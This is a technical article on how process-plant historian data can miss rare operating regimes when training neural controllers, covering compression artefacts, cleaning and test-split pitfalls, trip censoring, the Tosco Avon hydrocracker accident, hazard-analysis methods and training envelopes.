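2. When $N$ arrives, the software calculates the slope of the line from $A$ to $N$.
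3. If this slope lies between the limits, the software discards $S$ and makes $N$ the new snapshot. It works out new limits and keeps whichever are tighter, so the gap between them can only narrow.
4. If the slope lies outside the limits, the software archives $S$ and starts again from there.

Anyone who later asks for the data gets straight lines between the archived points.

Suppose the reactor has a pressure transmitter with a span of 50 bar, read every second. AVEVA suggests starting with a deviation of 1% or 2% of span for transmitters, and 2% here is 1 bar. The software archives 30.0 bar at 12:00:00, and the pressure holds steady for ten minutes. Then an upset begins, and the next readings are 30.4, 30.9, 33.0, 36.0, 34.0, 32.0 and 30.0 bar. The slope from 12:00:00 to the 30.9 reading is tiny because ten minutes separate the two, so the software discards the last steady value. The 33.0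 reading exceeds the allowed deviation, so the software archives the reading before it, 30.9. It later archives the peak of 36.0 and the return to 30.0.

The compression has kept the peak while discarding more than 600 values. The damage comes later, when an engineer exports the data at one row a minute to train a network.

| Time | True pressure (bar) | Exported pressure (bar) |
|---|---|---|
| 12:00:00 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
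| 12:05:00 | 30.0 | 30.4 |
| 12:10:00 | 30.0 | 30.9 |
| 12:10:04 | 36.0 | No row |
| 12:11:00 | 30.0 | 30.0 |

Instead of the spike, the exported data shows a slow rise that never happened. If an operator's move at 12:09:50 caused the spike, the exported pressure starts climbing almost ten minutes before the move. Mark Darby, another member of McMillan's panel, warns that heavy compression makes responses appear before their causes. A pulse smaller than 1 bar could be missing from the archive altogether.

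Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, measured how swinging-door compression affects three flow records from BP plants. The compression factor is the storage needed for the original data divided by the storage needed for the archive. Compression changed the mean and the variance, and at a factor of 4 it made two linear signals look non-linear. They suggest using data for analysis only at a factor of 3 or less, and then with caution. In an archive from Celanese Canada, only 5 of 21 signals met that limit, and one had a factor of 93.8. All three BP records came from steady operation, so the experiments did not test a transient. Thornhill and colleagues warn that compression may misstate a transient's size because the part of the signal it removes is correlated with the part it keeps.

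Michael Taube, also on McMillan's panel, calls compressed long-term history useless for machine learning, while Darby thinks that well-chosen compression settings cause no trouble. A setting that suits steady production can still ruin the record of an upset. AVEVA advises engineers to check trend displays for poor reproduction, but in an ordinary week those displays show steady production. Compression also saves less money than it once did. Buckbee estimates that a refinery's uncompressed loop data takes up to 15 MB an hour, or about 130 GB a year.

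Some information never reaches the historian. McMillan has seen large on-off valves take more than 100 seconds to move, and he wants plants to record the limit switches that show when a valve has reached its position. If the historian records only the command, the valve appears open while it is still moving. A hand valve in the field usually has no tag (a named signal in the historian), so opening it changes the flow path without leaving a record. Later processing cannot restore this information, so engineers have to fix the tags, sampling and compression before the next rare event.

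### Startups deleted as outliers

The most common cleaning rule removes any row more than three standard deviations from the mean, and it works badly on startups. The hypothetical plant has three 72-hour startups in five years. If its reactor temperature varies by about 1 K around 350 K in production and rises evenly from 300 K to 350 K in each startup, the standard deviation over the whole record is about 2.3 K. The rule then deletes every row below about 343 K, which is 86% of each startup. The last ten hours of each startup remain among the production rows without a label.

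Darby's own advice is more careful. He would cut rows with loops in the wrong mode, valves fully open or shut, large upsets, or little movement in the setpoints. These rules make sense for his purpose, which is fitting a model of a control loop in normal operation. But they would remove most startups (loops in manual), losses of cooling (valve fully open) and depressurings (large upset) from the training data of a controller that has to run the plant at all times.

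Gaps caused by deletion are the easiest to repair, as long as someone kept the raw data and the cleaning script. Buckbee recommends flagging startups, shutdowns, product transitions and other abnormal states in the historian, which would let an engineer leave startups out of one model and include them in another. Where nobody set such flags, software can detect some plant states. It also helps if the cleaning script prints how many episodes of each regime it removed, because a count of deleted rows will look harmless.

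### Rows that training outweighs

Training usually minimises the average squared error, which a rare regime hardly moves, as the earlier count of depressurings showed. If a share $p$ of the rows has $k$ times the error of the rest, the overall root-mean-square error rises by a factor of

$$\sqrt{1+p\,(k^2-1)}$$

If 0.1% of the rows have ten times the error of the rest, the overall root-mean-square error rises by a factor of $\sqrt{1+0.001\times 99}=1.048$, or about 5%. A network with a temperature error of 0.5 K in production and 5 K in the rare regime scores 0.52 K overall, which a summary with one decimal place would show as 0.5 K. Removing all the excess error in the rare regime would improve the score only as much as cutting the production error by about 5%, so training puts little pressure on the network to fix the problem.

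If each regime counts equally, the same network scores 3.6 K. Engineers can also train the network on that basis by giving each rare row 999 times the weight of a production row. However, a single faulty reading in a rare row then also counts 999 times as much, and a small network may get worse at production. The weighting also adds no new episodes, so a network that closely fits two heavily weighted depressurings may simply have memorised them.

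### Test scores that hide the gap

Trained networks are usually tested on held-back rows, often 20% chosen at random. In a startup logged every minute, 96% of those rows have a row from the minute before or after in the training set. The reactor warms by 50 K over 72 hours, or about 0.01 K a minute, so a program that copied the nearest training row would be accurate to about 0.01 K without having learned anything about startups. If a whole startup were held back instead, the program could only copy a different startup at the same hour, and it might be 5 K out if the crew in the copied startup had warmed the reactor faster.

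A neural network can copy in this way without anyone intending it. It can use any slowly drifting input, such as the level in a storage tank, as a timestamp to recognise the startup and recall the neighbouring rows.

Compression inflates the score further. If data with a compression factor of 10 is exported at the original sampling interval, about 90% of the rows lie on a straight line with their neighbours. Thornhill and colleagues use this to detect compression. A formula that extends a straight line through the last two readings would predict those rows perfectly.

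Splitting by whole episodes removes most of these effects. A restart belongs on the same side of the split as the trip that caused it, because they share the same leftover monomer and weather. With three startups, an engineer can train on two and test on the third, rotating so that each startup is tested once, and should report all three errors because the worst one matters most. If the record holds only one episode of a regime, this check is impossible, and the network's error in that regime should be reported as unknown, even when a random split gives a low error.

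### Moves that nobody should copy

Even a perfectly recorded episode may contain the wrong control actions. If an operator waits ten minutes to cut the initiator, a network trained to imitate the operator learns from ten one-minute rows to do nothing at high temperature. When the safety system acts first, the result depends on which column the engineer trains on. Suppose the reactor trips at 365 K while the control loop's output is still 1.8 kg of initiator an hour. A network trained to imitate that output learns to feed initiator at 365 K, while one trained on the measured flow learns to stop the feed, but only at the temperature where the trip has already stopped it.

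The same rows are good for training a network that predicts the plant, because the reactor cools after the initiator stops regardless of who stopped it or how late. Engineers should keep them for the predictive model and take the target moves for imitation from another source, such as an experienced crew working through the event on a simulator.

### Episodes that a trip cut short

When a trip at 365 K stops the initiator, nobody can tell from the record whether the reactor would otherwise have peaked at, say, 367 K or run away. Statisticians call such data censored. A predictive network trained on them has no examples of the reactor above 365 K with the initiator still flowing, the condition under which a wrong prediction would be most dangerous.

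Censoring can also corrupt the scores in offline reinforcement learning. With the reward used earlier, the negative squared distance from target, a slow but successful startup might average −0.16 per row over its first 60 rows and almost zero afterwards, for a total of about −9.6. A startup that trips after 20 rows at the same average totals −3.2. The failed startup scores better, with a third of the total penalty, because penalties stop accumulating when it trips.

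A penalty on the trip itself corrects the ranking if it is larger than 6.4 in this case. The alternative is to estimate the missing rows with a simulator. Either way, somebody has to mark the trip in the data, because training software may otherwise treat the last row as a normal finish.

### The hydrocracker at Tosco Avon

On 21 January 1997, a pipe leaving a reactor burst at the Tosco Avon refinery in Martinez, California. The escaping oil and hydrogen exploded, injuring 46 people and killing an operator who was checking a temperature panel under the reactor. The reactor, a hydrocracker, used hydrogen and five beds of catalyst to break heavy oil into lighter products. The reaction gives off heat, and a rise of 20°F almost doubles its rate. Operators control it by injecting cold hydrogen, called quench, between the beds.

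According to EPA's accident report (1998), a written rule required operators to depressure the reactors at 300 psi a minute as soon as any temperature went 50°F above normal or passed 800°F (427°C). The investigators found documents on three earlier temperature excursions.

| Excursion | What operators did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 23 July 1992 | Added quench, stopped the feed, then depressured at 100 psi a minute | Temperature under control; grass fire at the flare |
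| 19 March 1996 | Stopped the oil feed 17 minutes after the first bed passed 800°F; did not depressure | Peak of 1,000°F, then cooling |
| 19 January 1997 | Added quench, stopped the feed, cut the furnace fuel; did not depressure | Peak of 998°F; oil back in about an hour later |
| 21 January 1997 | Adjusted quench and furnace; did not depressure | Pipe burst about seven minutes after the first alarm |

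A network trained to imitate the operators on one-minute rows from the three earlier events would learn to add quench and stop the feed. The 1996 excursion alone would supply at least 13 rows in which a bed was over the limit and nobody depressured, while the 1992 excursion would supply one row in which somebody did. The network would therefore put the probability of depressuring in any given minute at 1 in 14 or less. A controller that took the most probable action would never depressure. One that drew its actions at random with those odds would still have a 60% chance of not depressuring during the last seven minutes on 21 January.

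The data logger kept its files for one month, and Tosco had it out of service from 10 to 20 January 1997 while trying a replacement. On the day of the accident, its disk would therefore have held none of the three excursions.

Scoring the outcomes would probably have made things worse. EPA found that operators who skipped depressuring had always regained control without damaging equipment, while those who used the slower system had seen grass fires and, once, a pump seal failure that released vapour. The faster system also shut down production. With a reward for production and a penalty for fires, offline reinforcement learning would have rated depressuring as the worse choice. But after two harmless outcomes, the chance of disaster each time could still be as high as 78%, at 95% confidence. Operators remembered many more excursions than the documents show, but even after 20 harmless ones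 the chance could be as high as 14%.

The measurements also had gaps. Only 40 of each reactor's 96 thermocouples fed the control room. The other 56, which included those at the hottest points, could be read only at the panel under the reactor. Between its hourly records, the logger's historian stored a new value only if the temperature had changed by more than 7°F, but the operating guidelines called for action at 5°F above normal. When the investigators simulated a 5°F change, the stored data did not change.

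The logger also showed any temperature above 1,400°F as zero. At 7:38:20 pm, three minutes before the explosion, the four outlet readings of the bottom bed were 1,255.7, 0, 783.0 and 705.8°F. Their average is 686°F, within the normal operating range of 650 to 690°F. Twenty seconds earlier the average had been 739°F, so a network fed the average would have received data showing the reactor returning to normal while it was running away.

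The operators had trouble with the same readings. The display jumped between high, normal and zero values, the logger had malfunctioned the day before, and a chart of another point in the same bed looked normal. One operator, worried that the reactor was losing heat, closed the quench valve to the bottom bed by hand. A colleague who didn't know this reopened it a minute or two later. A network that imitated this row would learn to cut the cooling as the bed's outlet temperatures rose.

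Tosco rebuilt the unit to depressure automatically when temperatures rise abnormally high. IChemE recommends this for hydrocrackers in general because a runaway leaves operators too little time to respond reliably. Automatic depressuring is the right protection, but excursions on the rebuilt unit should end when the system activates, so the historian will hold few examples, good or bad, of what an operator would have done next.

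## How hazard analysts find the missing regimes

Engineers checking training data for gaps have to list the plant's operating regimes from its design, written procedures and history, because the historian contains only regimes that occurred and were recorded. A depressuring that never happened leaves no rows and can't be inferred from the other rows. Records of events that did happen can also be lost. At Tosco Avon, EPA's investigators learned about the earlier temperature excursions from paperwork and operators because the data logger no longer held them. Once the list is made, engineers can use the historian to count the episodes of each regime.

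### The operating phases in US law

A US plant that handles enough hazardous material already has a partial list of its operating regimes, because OSHA's process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires written procedures with steps for each of seven operating phases. The polymerisation reactor examples are illustrative.

| Phase in the rule | In the reactor |
|---|---|
| Initial startup | The first startup of the new unit, probably before the historian's record begins |
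| Normal operations | Holding each grade at its setpoints |
| Temporary operations | Running on the spare cooling pump while the main one is under repair |
| Emergency shutdown | Stopping the initiator and depressuring to the flare |
| Emergency operations | Keeping a full reactor cool after the cooling water fails |
| Normal shutdown | Ramping down the feeds and emptying the reactor |
| Startup after a turnaround (a maintenance shutdown) or an emergency shutdown | Refilling and reheating the reactor |

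EPA's counterpart rule, in eCFR's *Operating procedures*, uses the same phases. They make a good first draft but leave gaps. They omit standby, when a unit waits without feed during troubleshooting or repairs, although CSB counts it as a transient operation. Grade changes and feed switches also lack their own phases, and the last phase combines cold startups with hot restarts.

A plant can have a procedure for every phase without anyone having studied the hazards of every phase. The binding text requires the hazard analysis to address "the hazards of the process", with no exception for rare modes. According to Bridges and Marshall, the explicit mention of non-routine activities is in Appendix C, which OSHA's *Compliance Guidelines and Recommendations for Process Safety Management* labels nonmandatory. After the heater explosion at Ashland Oil, Kentucky's inspectors cited the refinery because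 its hazard analysis of the crude unit covered only normal operation.

The same weakness came up again in 2018, when a fluid catalytic cracking unit exploded during a shutdown at the Husky refinery in Superior, Wisconsin. The unit cracks heavy oil with hot catalyst powder that circulates between a reactor full of hydrocarbons and a regenerator full of air. The circulation helps keep the air and hydrocarbons apart (CSB, 2022), but it stopped during the shutdown, and for about four hours air leaked past closed valves that were never meant to be gas-tight. CSB calculated that 0.2% of the air blown into the regenerator would have been enough to make an explosive mixture downstream.

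A unit like this can run safely for years, and data from those years would not reveal the leak. Records of earlier shutdowns might not have helped much either, because the refinery was not monitoring oxygen in that equipment. According to a public presentation by CSB (2023), the refinery's failings included a hazard analysis method that missed some transient hazards. The shutdown procedure also contradicted the technology licensor's guidance, and the refinery had not included the licensor's manual in its process safety information. Analysts listing regimes should therefore read the licensor's manual as well as the site's own procedures. CSB later asked OSHA for guidance on hazard analysis, as Safety+Health's *Chemical Safety Board calls on OSHA to provide guidance* reports.

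### Documents, logs and people

A cause-and-effect chart shows what the safety instrumented system does. Each row is a condition that trips the plant, each column is a valve or motor, and a cross marks each item the system acts on. In the reactor, high temperature might stop the initiator and open the flare valve, while a loss of jacket flow might stop both feeds and leave the flare valve shut. These trips leave the plant in different line-ups, so they start different regimes. Trips with identical crosses start the same regime unless the cause changes what operators must do next. The chart or its notes should also show which trips have a startup override. The chart doesn't show hand valves or trips bypassed with a wire.

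Relief calculations cover emergencies that may never have occurred at the plant. Engineers sizing a relief valve or flare line consider cases such as fire, loss of cooling, power failure, a blocked outlet and a runaway reaction. OSHA requires plants to keep the relief system's design basis, so the list of cases should be on file, but it may be incomplete. Bridges and Marshall report that analysis of non-routine modes led plants to replace 3% to 6% of relief valves with larger ones. The figure comes from their own consultancy, but even a lower one would mean that the original engineers sometimes overlooked a case.

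Analysts can check the historian against trip and alarm logs. Every trip in the safety system's log should have a matching episode in the training data, and a trip without one points to a fault in recording or cleaning. The logs also show near misses, such as a high-temperature alarm that cleared a few degrees below the trip. Incident reports add the circumstances of such events. OSHA requires the hazard analysis to identify earlier incidents that had a likely potential for catastrophic consequences, so a plant should already have collected its own reports. Reports from similar plants are also useful because they describe events that the plant's own historian cannot contain.

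Operators know about practices that nobody has written down. It is better to ask them when they last put the temperature loop in manual and why, or what the night shift does when the laboratory is closed, than to ask "Do you follow the startup procedure?", because they will probably say yes. The OSHA rule already requires employers to consult employees on hazard analyses.

The management-of-change file records temporary arrangements, because the review has to state how long each change will last. If a hose bypassed a cooler for six weeks, that period was an operating regime, and the file gives its dates. Permanent changes matter because an episode from before a new pump or catalyst may no longer describe the plant. A recorded change can also carry an unrecognised hazard. Husky, for example, changed the venting in its shutdown procedure without noticing that this raised the risk of oxygen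 building up.

With two lists from different sources, an engineer can estimate how many regimes are on neither. Suppose that the design documents yield $n_1$ regimes, the operators name $n_2$, and $m$ are on both lists. If the sources are independent, the total is about

$$N \approx \frac{n_1 n_2}{m}$$

If documents yield 15 regimes, operators name 12, and 9 appear on both lists, the estimated total is 15 × 12 / 9 = 20. The two lists together contain 18 regimes, so about two are still missing. The true number is probably higher, because designers and operators tend to overlook the same obscure cases. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate fish populations. For plant regimes, it is only a rough guide to whether a third source is worth the time.

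### The Transient Operation HAZOP

An ordinary HAZOP reviews equipment, usually assuming that the plant is running. Bridges and Marshall say that the team at BP's Texas City refinery studied the isomerisation unit this way and decided that the column's highest level switch was not critical. The team expected devices in neighbouring units to reveal a level problem, and an operator to notice it on his rounds. During a startup, neighbouring units fluctuate anyway, and operators routinely filled the column past the switch.

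Ostrowski and Keim's Chemical Processing article describes ExxonMobil's alternative, the Transient Operation HAZOP, which reviews tasks and procedures. The method covers two categories of operation and, within each, only the operations that could cause a sudden loss of containment.

| Category | What it includes |
|---|---|
| Non-routine (planned but infrequent) | Startup or shutdown of a unit or of major equipment within it; running with a pump, compressor or boiler out of service; inventory shortages or excesses; tests that could shut the unit down; unusual feeds or grades |
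| Abnormal (unplanned) | Operation outside design specifications; a runaway that routine corrections cannot stop; unplanned line-ups; unscheduled shutdown; emergency actions by operators; a leak already under way |

The study proceeds as follows.

1. The site forms a team like that for an ordinary HAZOP, with a leader trained in the method. Ostrowski and Keim recommend two operators, preferably from different shifts, who know how crews actually do the work.
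2. The leader, the operators and a process engineer screen the unit's activities and procedures and pick out the higher-risk ones.
3. The team gathers the drawings, procedures and incident reports, and invites employees and contractors to raise concerns.
4. The whole team reads the incident reports and the concerns, and the leader and process engineer ask about risky practices that nobody has documented. The team then settles the list of tasks.
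5. For each procedure, the team checks the format and divides the steps into related sequences. It asks whether a deficiency in a sequence could have serious consequences. If not, someone marks the margin and the team moves on.
6. If the answer is yes, the team asks the same about each step in the sequence. Where a step could cause serious harm, the team examines it with the help of guide words and decides whether a written instruction is enough or the plant needs new hardware or control logic.
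7. Simple corrections go straight into the procedure. Everything else becomes an item on the HAZOP worksheet.
8. The team walks through the unit for two to four hours, checking such things as labels, valve locations and whether people could isolate equipment in an emergency.

The method has 20 guide words, and the article explains four of them. Teams use "who" to check whether the procedure makes clear who does the step and how many people it takes. They use "what" to examine the purpose of a series of steps, and this is where they find missing steps, such as a nitrogen purge of a flare line. "When" covers order and timing, for example when one crew is commissioning the flare line while another is putting equipment under pressure. "How long" covers durations, such as the length of a purge.

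By late 2008 ExxonMobil had analysed about 1,200 findings from 27 completed transient studies, or roughly 44 per study. The company schedules a transient study after a unit's second HAZOP cycle, because repeating ordinary HAZOPs turns up fewer new findings each time. The article doesn't divide the 1,200 findings by severity, so many may be small corrections to wording. Still, ExxonMobil was studying its own plants and had no obvious reason to pay for studies that found nothing.

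The unscreened task list is more useful for training data than the screened one. Step 2 may remove an ordinary grade change because it cannot cause a leak, yet a neural controller will have to carry it out every week. The method also depends heavily on documents, although step 4 looks beyond them. CSB concluded that ExxonMobil's own Torrance refinery was running its catalytic cracking unit without proper procedures before an explosion in 2015, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB issues final report on 2015 FCC unit blast at ExxonMobil refinery*. The refinery had reused an earlier departure from procedure without analysing the current conditions well enough. A team that reviewed only current procedures would have found none for that regime.

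### The procedure HAZOP

A procedure HAZOP applies guide words to each action in a procedure. Bridges and Marshall call it the oldest form of HAZOP. It began at ICI, where analysts asked what happens if someone skips a step or does it wrong. ICI then divided these two questions into more specific guide words. The long set has seven or eight, depending on whether the team uses "missing".

The table applies the long set to an invented startup step for the reactor: "At 340 K, start the initiator pump and set its flow to 0.5 kg an hour."

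| Guide word | Deviation in this step |
|---|---|
| Missing | No earlier step tells the operator to check that the jacket has cooling |
| Skip | No initiator goes in, and unreacted monomer builds up |
| Part of | The operator starts the pump but leaves the flow setting at 2.0 from the last run |
| More | The operator sets 1.5 instead of 0.5 |
| Less | The operator sets 0.05, so the reaction is slow and monomer builds up |
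| Out of sequence | Initiator goes in at 320 K, accumulates because it breaks down slowly when cool, and reacts in a rush later |
| As well as | To save time, the operator also switches the temperature loop to automatic |
| Other than, or reverse | The operator starts the pump of the neighbouring reactor |

For each deviation, the team looks for a cause more specific than "operator error", such as a confusing display or two pumps with similar labels. It then lists consequences and safeguards, as in any HAZOP. An engineer checking training data can also ask whether the record contains a startup in which the deviation occurred. A record of three clean startups, for example, has no data on how a cold reactor behaves after initiator has built up in it.

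The short set has only two guide phrases, "step not performed" and "step performed wrong". Bridges and Marshall recommend the long set for procedures with extreme hazards and the short set for complex or costly ones. Simpler tasks get a what-if discussion of the whole procedure. Steps that begin with "check" or "verify" need no separate analysis, because they appear as safeguards against errors in other steps. If the written procedures are less than 90% accurate, the plant should rewrite them before holding the study.

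Their worked example is the loss-of-cooling procedure for the alkylation unit. The team used the short set to find that operators did two steps in the opposite order from the written one, and recommended changing the document to match the practice. The team also found that an operator who reads "block in" where the procedure means "close" could leave the flow control valve open, which would let too much feed through when the unit restarted.

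The long set takes time, but less than many managers fear. In 1991 and 1992, a team studied a Phillips polyethylene plant in Pasadena, Texas, that had been rebuilt after an explosion. The equipment HAZOP covered about 200 nodes in 3.5 weeks. The team then covered about 700 procedure steps in 2.5 weeks of 40 hours each, or under nine minutes a step.

*Lessons Learned from Scenarios Found during PHA of Startup* (Bridges and Bridges, 2020) describes a hazard that a team found in the startup of acetylene reactors at an ethylene plant in Jubail, Saudi Arabia. Operators had to raise the temperature by hand, 1°C every five minutes, while watching for spikes. The plant had no adequate safeguard if they went too fast, and the reactor shell could have failed. The team recommended new control logic and automatic trips. Historian data from careful startups would show only the slow ramp. An engineer could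 easily mistake it for operator habit and let a controller speed it up.

### How much a generic startup entry finds

Many teams do not analyse the operating procedures and instead add a single line, "deviation during startup", to the equipment HAZOP. Bridges and Marshall claim that the common approaches to analysing continuous operation find only about 5% to 10% of the accident scenarios in startup, shutdown and online maintenance. Bridges and Bridges give the same figure for the single-line entry.

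The figure of 5% to 10% seems to be an estimate from experience. In 2011 Bridges and Clark wrote that such entries catch "a fraction" of the accidents, and gave 10% in a table of methods. Five years later Bridges and Marshall gave 5% to 10%, but they describe no count or comparison behind it. They also write in their abstract that studies which leave out non-routine modes altogether miss perhaps 70% of the scenarios. Such studies would then find 30%, several times as many as a study with a startup entry, which makes no sense.

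William Bridges, who co-wrote all three papers, is president of Process Improvement Institute. On its page *PHA of Non-normal Operating Modes*, the firm offers to lead these studies for clients. His 2016 co-author, Mike Marshall, worked at OSHA, although the paper says that it is not an OSHA policy document. Any such percentage also requires the total number of scenarios at a plant, which nobody knows. The nearest substitute is the number that a procedure HAZOP finds, which depends on how finely the team divides the scenarios.

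The best evidence from the same firm is the Jubail study. The team spent 14 days on equipment and made 80 recommendations (5.7 a day), then spent 5 days on procedures and made 42 more (8.4 a day). Bridges and Bridges credit the procedure work with 80% of the study's total risk reduction, worth about 200 million dollars by their own valuation. The 42 recommendations addressed problems the equipment HAZOP had missed, but nobody measured how many of them a generic startup entry would have caught.

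CSB's finding about Husky and ExxonMobil's 1,200 findings also suggest that equipment-based studies miss a good deal. Primatech, another consultancy, says that hazard scenarios generally differ between operating modes and that some companies study only normal operation. None of these sources gives a percentage. It is reasonable to conclude that a single startup line is a poor way to search for hazards, and to leave the 5% to 10% figure out of any calculation. To get its own figure, a plant could have the team complete the generic entry first, then do the procedure HAZOP and count how many of the final scenarios the generic entry had already listed.

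### Searching the historian

The data can contain episodes that no document mentions. The easiest place to start looking is the mode tags, the historian signals that record whether each loop is in automatic or manual, whether each pump is running and whether the supervisory program is on. Twelve on/off signals have 4,096 possible combinations, of which a five-year record might contain 40. An engineer can list those 40 with the time spent in each and the number of separate visits, then ask operators about the rare ones. The combinations that never occurred are little help, since most are impossible or pointless. This search misses any change without a tag, such as an opened hand valve, and changes of objective, because a grade change can begin with every loop in automatic.

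State detection uses the measurements to label each period as steady, ramping, stopped and so on. Some rules are simple thresholds, for example that a startup begins when feed flow rises above zero after hours at zero. A common kind of test for steadiness compares two estimates of the noise in $n$ successive readings:

$$R=\frac{2\sum_{i=1}^{n}(x_i-\bar{x})^2}{\sum_{i=2}^{n}(x_i-x_{i-1})^2}$$

The numerator grows if the readings drift away from their average $\bar{x}$, while the denominator depends mostly on the jitter from one reading to the next. If the plant is steady and the noise is random, $R$ is close to 1. Suppose a startup warms the reactor by 50 K in 72 hours, and the temperature is recorded every minute with noise of 0.2 K. Over one hour the temperature drifts only 0.7 K, but $R$ is about 2, whereas steady readings would exceed 1.4 only about 1% of the time.

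The test fails if operators pause a startup at a constant temperature, because $R$ falls back to 1 and the software labels the pause as steady. Compression causes the opposite error because the straight lines between archived points have almost no jitter, which can make $R$ large in ordinary production.

Clustering needs no rules in advance. The software groups rows with similar readings, and an engineer works out what each group means. The widely used k-means method places a chosen number of centres to minimise the total squared distance from each row to its nearest centre. Like training on average error, this favours common rows. The hypothetical plant has about 2.55 million rows of steady production and 30 rows of depressuring. If the depressuring rows lie 20 standard deviations from the production average, giving them their own centre would reduce the total by about $30 \times 20^2 =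 12{,}000$. If production readings follow a bell curve, splitting them in half would reduce it by $2/\pi$ per row, or about 1.6 million in total. The software will therefore divide steady production into meaningless halves long before it separates the depressurings.

Density-based clustering avoids that problem, but it forms groups only where enough rows lie close together and labels the rest as noise. With a minimum of 50 rows, it labels both depressurings as noise, along with faulty readings. An engineer who uses this method should therefore read through the noise for rare regimes. Cutting the record into episodes at each change of mode and clustering the episodes also helps, because a 15-minute depressuring then counts as much as a week of production.

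Even perfect clustering can find only regimes that occur in the historian data, so its results are most useful when an engineer compares them with the list of regimes from the documents. If a listed regime matches no episodes, the data has a gap. When a group of episodes matches nothing on the list, operators are probably doing something without a procedure, and the hazard analysts should be told.

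### The coverage table

A coverage table sets out the comparison, with a row for each regime. The table below uses invented entries for the hypothetical plant, whose main unit is the polymerisation reactor and whose record runs from October 2021 to September 2026. The plant fitted a larger jacket cooling pump during its maintenance shutdown in spring 2024.

| Regime | Episodes | Date of last one | Same equipment since? | Who acted | Instruments in range? | Verdict |
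|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady production | About 260 runs | September 2026 | Yes, for about 120 | Control loops | Yes | Covered |
| Six grade changes in the usual order | About 43 of each | September 2026 | Yes, for about 20 of each | Supervisory program | Yes, except the online analyser | Covered, using laboratory results for quality |
| The other 24 grade changes | 0 | None | – | – | – | Missing |
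| Switch of monomer supplier | 2 | June 2026 | Yes, for 1 | Control loops | Flow reads wrong if the density differs | Thin |
| Planned shutdown | 1 | April 2024 | No | Operators | Not at low flow | Missing |
| Startup after maintenance | 1 | May 2024 | Yes | Operators | Not at low flow | Thin |
| Startup after depressuring | 2 | November 2025 | Yes, for 1 | Operators | Not at low flow | Thin |
| Emergency depressuring | 2 | November 2025 | Yes, for 1 | Safety system | Pressure only | Thin, with no operator moves to copy |
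| Hot restart after a trip | 0 | None | – | – | – | Missing |
| Total loss of cooling water | 0 | None | – | – | – | Missing |
| Hand bypass around the jacket valve open | Not known | Not known | – | Operators | No tag on the bypass | Unknown |

A regime counts as "covered" here if the data include at least 14 episodes of it on the present equipment, with reliable readings of the variables that matter. The threshold is 14 because the chance of missing something that happens in one episode out of five is then $0.8^{14}$, or 4.4%. For something that happens in one episode out of 20, the same assurance takes about 60 episodes. A regime is "thin" if it has between one and 13 usable episodes, and "missing" if it has none. The planned shutdown counts as missing because the crew carried it out with the old pump.

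The column for who acted determines what an episode can be used for. The safety system carried out both depressurings, so they can train a network that predicts plant behavior but not one that imitates operators. "Not known" has to stay separate from zero, because an engineer who entered 0 for the hand bypass would be claiming that it never happened, and the historian has no signal that could show whether it did.

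Analysts can also check the table by comparing startups with stops. A plant that was running at both ends of the record must have started as many times as it stopped. Here the three startups match one planned shutdown and two depressurings. If the trip log showed a fourth stop, the record would have to contain a fourth startup, perhaps a hot restart that a range-based rule had labelled as production.

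Someone also has to update the table after every management-of-change review. If the plant replaced the cooling pump again next month, no regime would have a usable episode until the plant had run in that regime with the new pump, however many rows the historian held.

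## What a training envelope is and how to compute one

A training envelope is the region, drawn by a stated method, where the training data cover inputs and actions densely enough for engineers to rely on the learned model. A row of data that fails the method's numerical test is off-support. The controller needs this test at every control interval, even in a regime that the coverage table marks as covered, because the reactor can still reach a combination of readings and moves that appears in no recorded run. Two competent engineers can draw quite different envelopes around the same data, so an envelope means little without its method and threshold.

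Some papers call this region a validity domain or a trust region. *Optimization with Dynamic Constraint Learning (DCL)* (2026) notes that "trust region" can mislead, because in optimisation it means the area around an algorithm's current guess where a local approximation holds.

### The envelope and the plant's other limits

A plant already has several boundaries, and the envelope is easy to confuse with them. The figures for the polymerisation reactor are illustrative.

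| Boundary | In the reactor | Where it comes from | What moves it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operating window | 348 to 352 K | Product quality and cost | A new product specification |
| Trip point | 365 K | The safe limit, minus a margin for the safety system to act | A slower valve or a different sensor |
| Safe operating limit | 375 K | The chemistry and the strength of the equipment | A new catalyst, or corrosion |
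| Operational design domain | Six grades, two approved monomer suppliers, either cooling pump | A declaration that the controller is fit for these conditions | A decision to widen or narrow the declaration |
| Training envelope | Readings and moves close to recorded ones | A calculation on the training data | Retraining, or a change of method |

The window, the trip point and the safe limit also exist in plants without a neural network. They usually apply to one variable at a time, and retraining a network doesn't change them.

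The term "operational design domain" comes from self-driving cars, where it means the conditions in which the automated system should work, such as weather, place and time of day. Europe's aviation regulator has extended the idea to any AI-based system. The domain covers both the range of each parameter and the relations between parameters, such as how a car's minimum turning radius depends on its speed. Experts usually define it early in a project. *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (Christensen, Köster and colleagues, 2026) proposes computing it from recorded data instead.

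For a plant, it seems better to keep the declared domain and the envelope separate, because the gap between them shows which data are missing. Christensen and colleagues found a large gap when they drew a region around 622,110 recorded states of an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose correct domain they already knew. The region included only 63% of the test points that belonged in the domain, because the recorded states did not cover the rest.

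A situation can be inside or outside the envelope, and inside or outside safe limits, in any combination.

| | Inside safe limits | Outside safe limits |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the envelope | Steady production at 350 K | Overfilling the column at Texas City, which operators did routinely during startups |
| Outside the envelope | One of the 24 grade changes the plant has never made, with normal temperature and pressure throughout | Cooling fails and the reactor passes 375 K with initiator still flowing, when every recorded excursion ended in a trip at 365 K |

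A network trained on the Texas City startups would have had plenty of data on overfilling, so an envelope test would not have flagged it. In the new grade change, the safety instrumented system does not trip because no safety limit is reached, but the controller is extrapolating beyond its training data.

### A pair that the plant never recorded

Suppose an engineer has 10,000 rows of data from steady production of one grade. The initiator feed averages 2.0 kg an hour with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the jacket temperature averages 338 K with a standard deviation of 1 K. Their correlation is −0.95, because more initiator produces more heat and the temperature loop responds by cooling the jacket.

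The neural controller now proposes 2.2 kg of initiator an hour with the jacket at 340 K. About 230 of the rows have at least that much initiator, and about 230 have a jacket at least that warm, but no row has both. The extra initiator soon raises the heat of reaction by about 5%, because the radical concentration is roughly proportional to the square root of the initiator concentration. The temperature difference that drives the cooling also shrinks by 17%, from 12 K to 10 K, so the reactor starts to warm.

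Both values are two standard deviations above average, so the pair is (2, 2) in standardised units. The pair 2.2 kg an hour and 336 K, or (2, −2), is an ordinary response to extra heat. An envelope should include the ordinary pair and exclude the new one, (2, 2).

### Ranges and hulls

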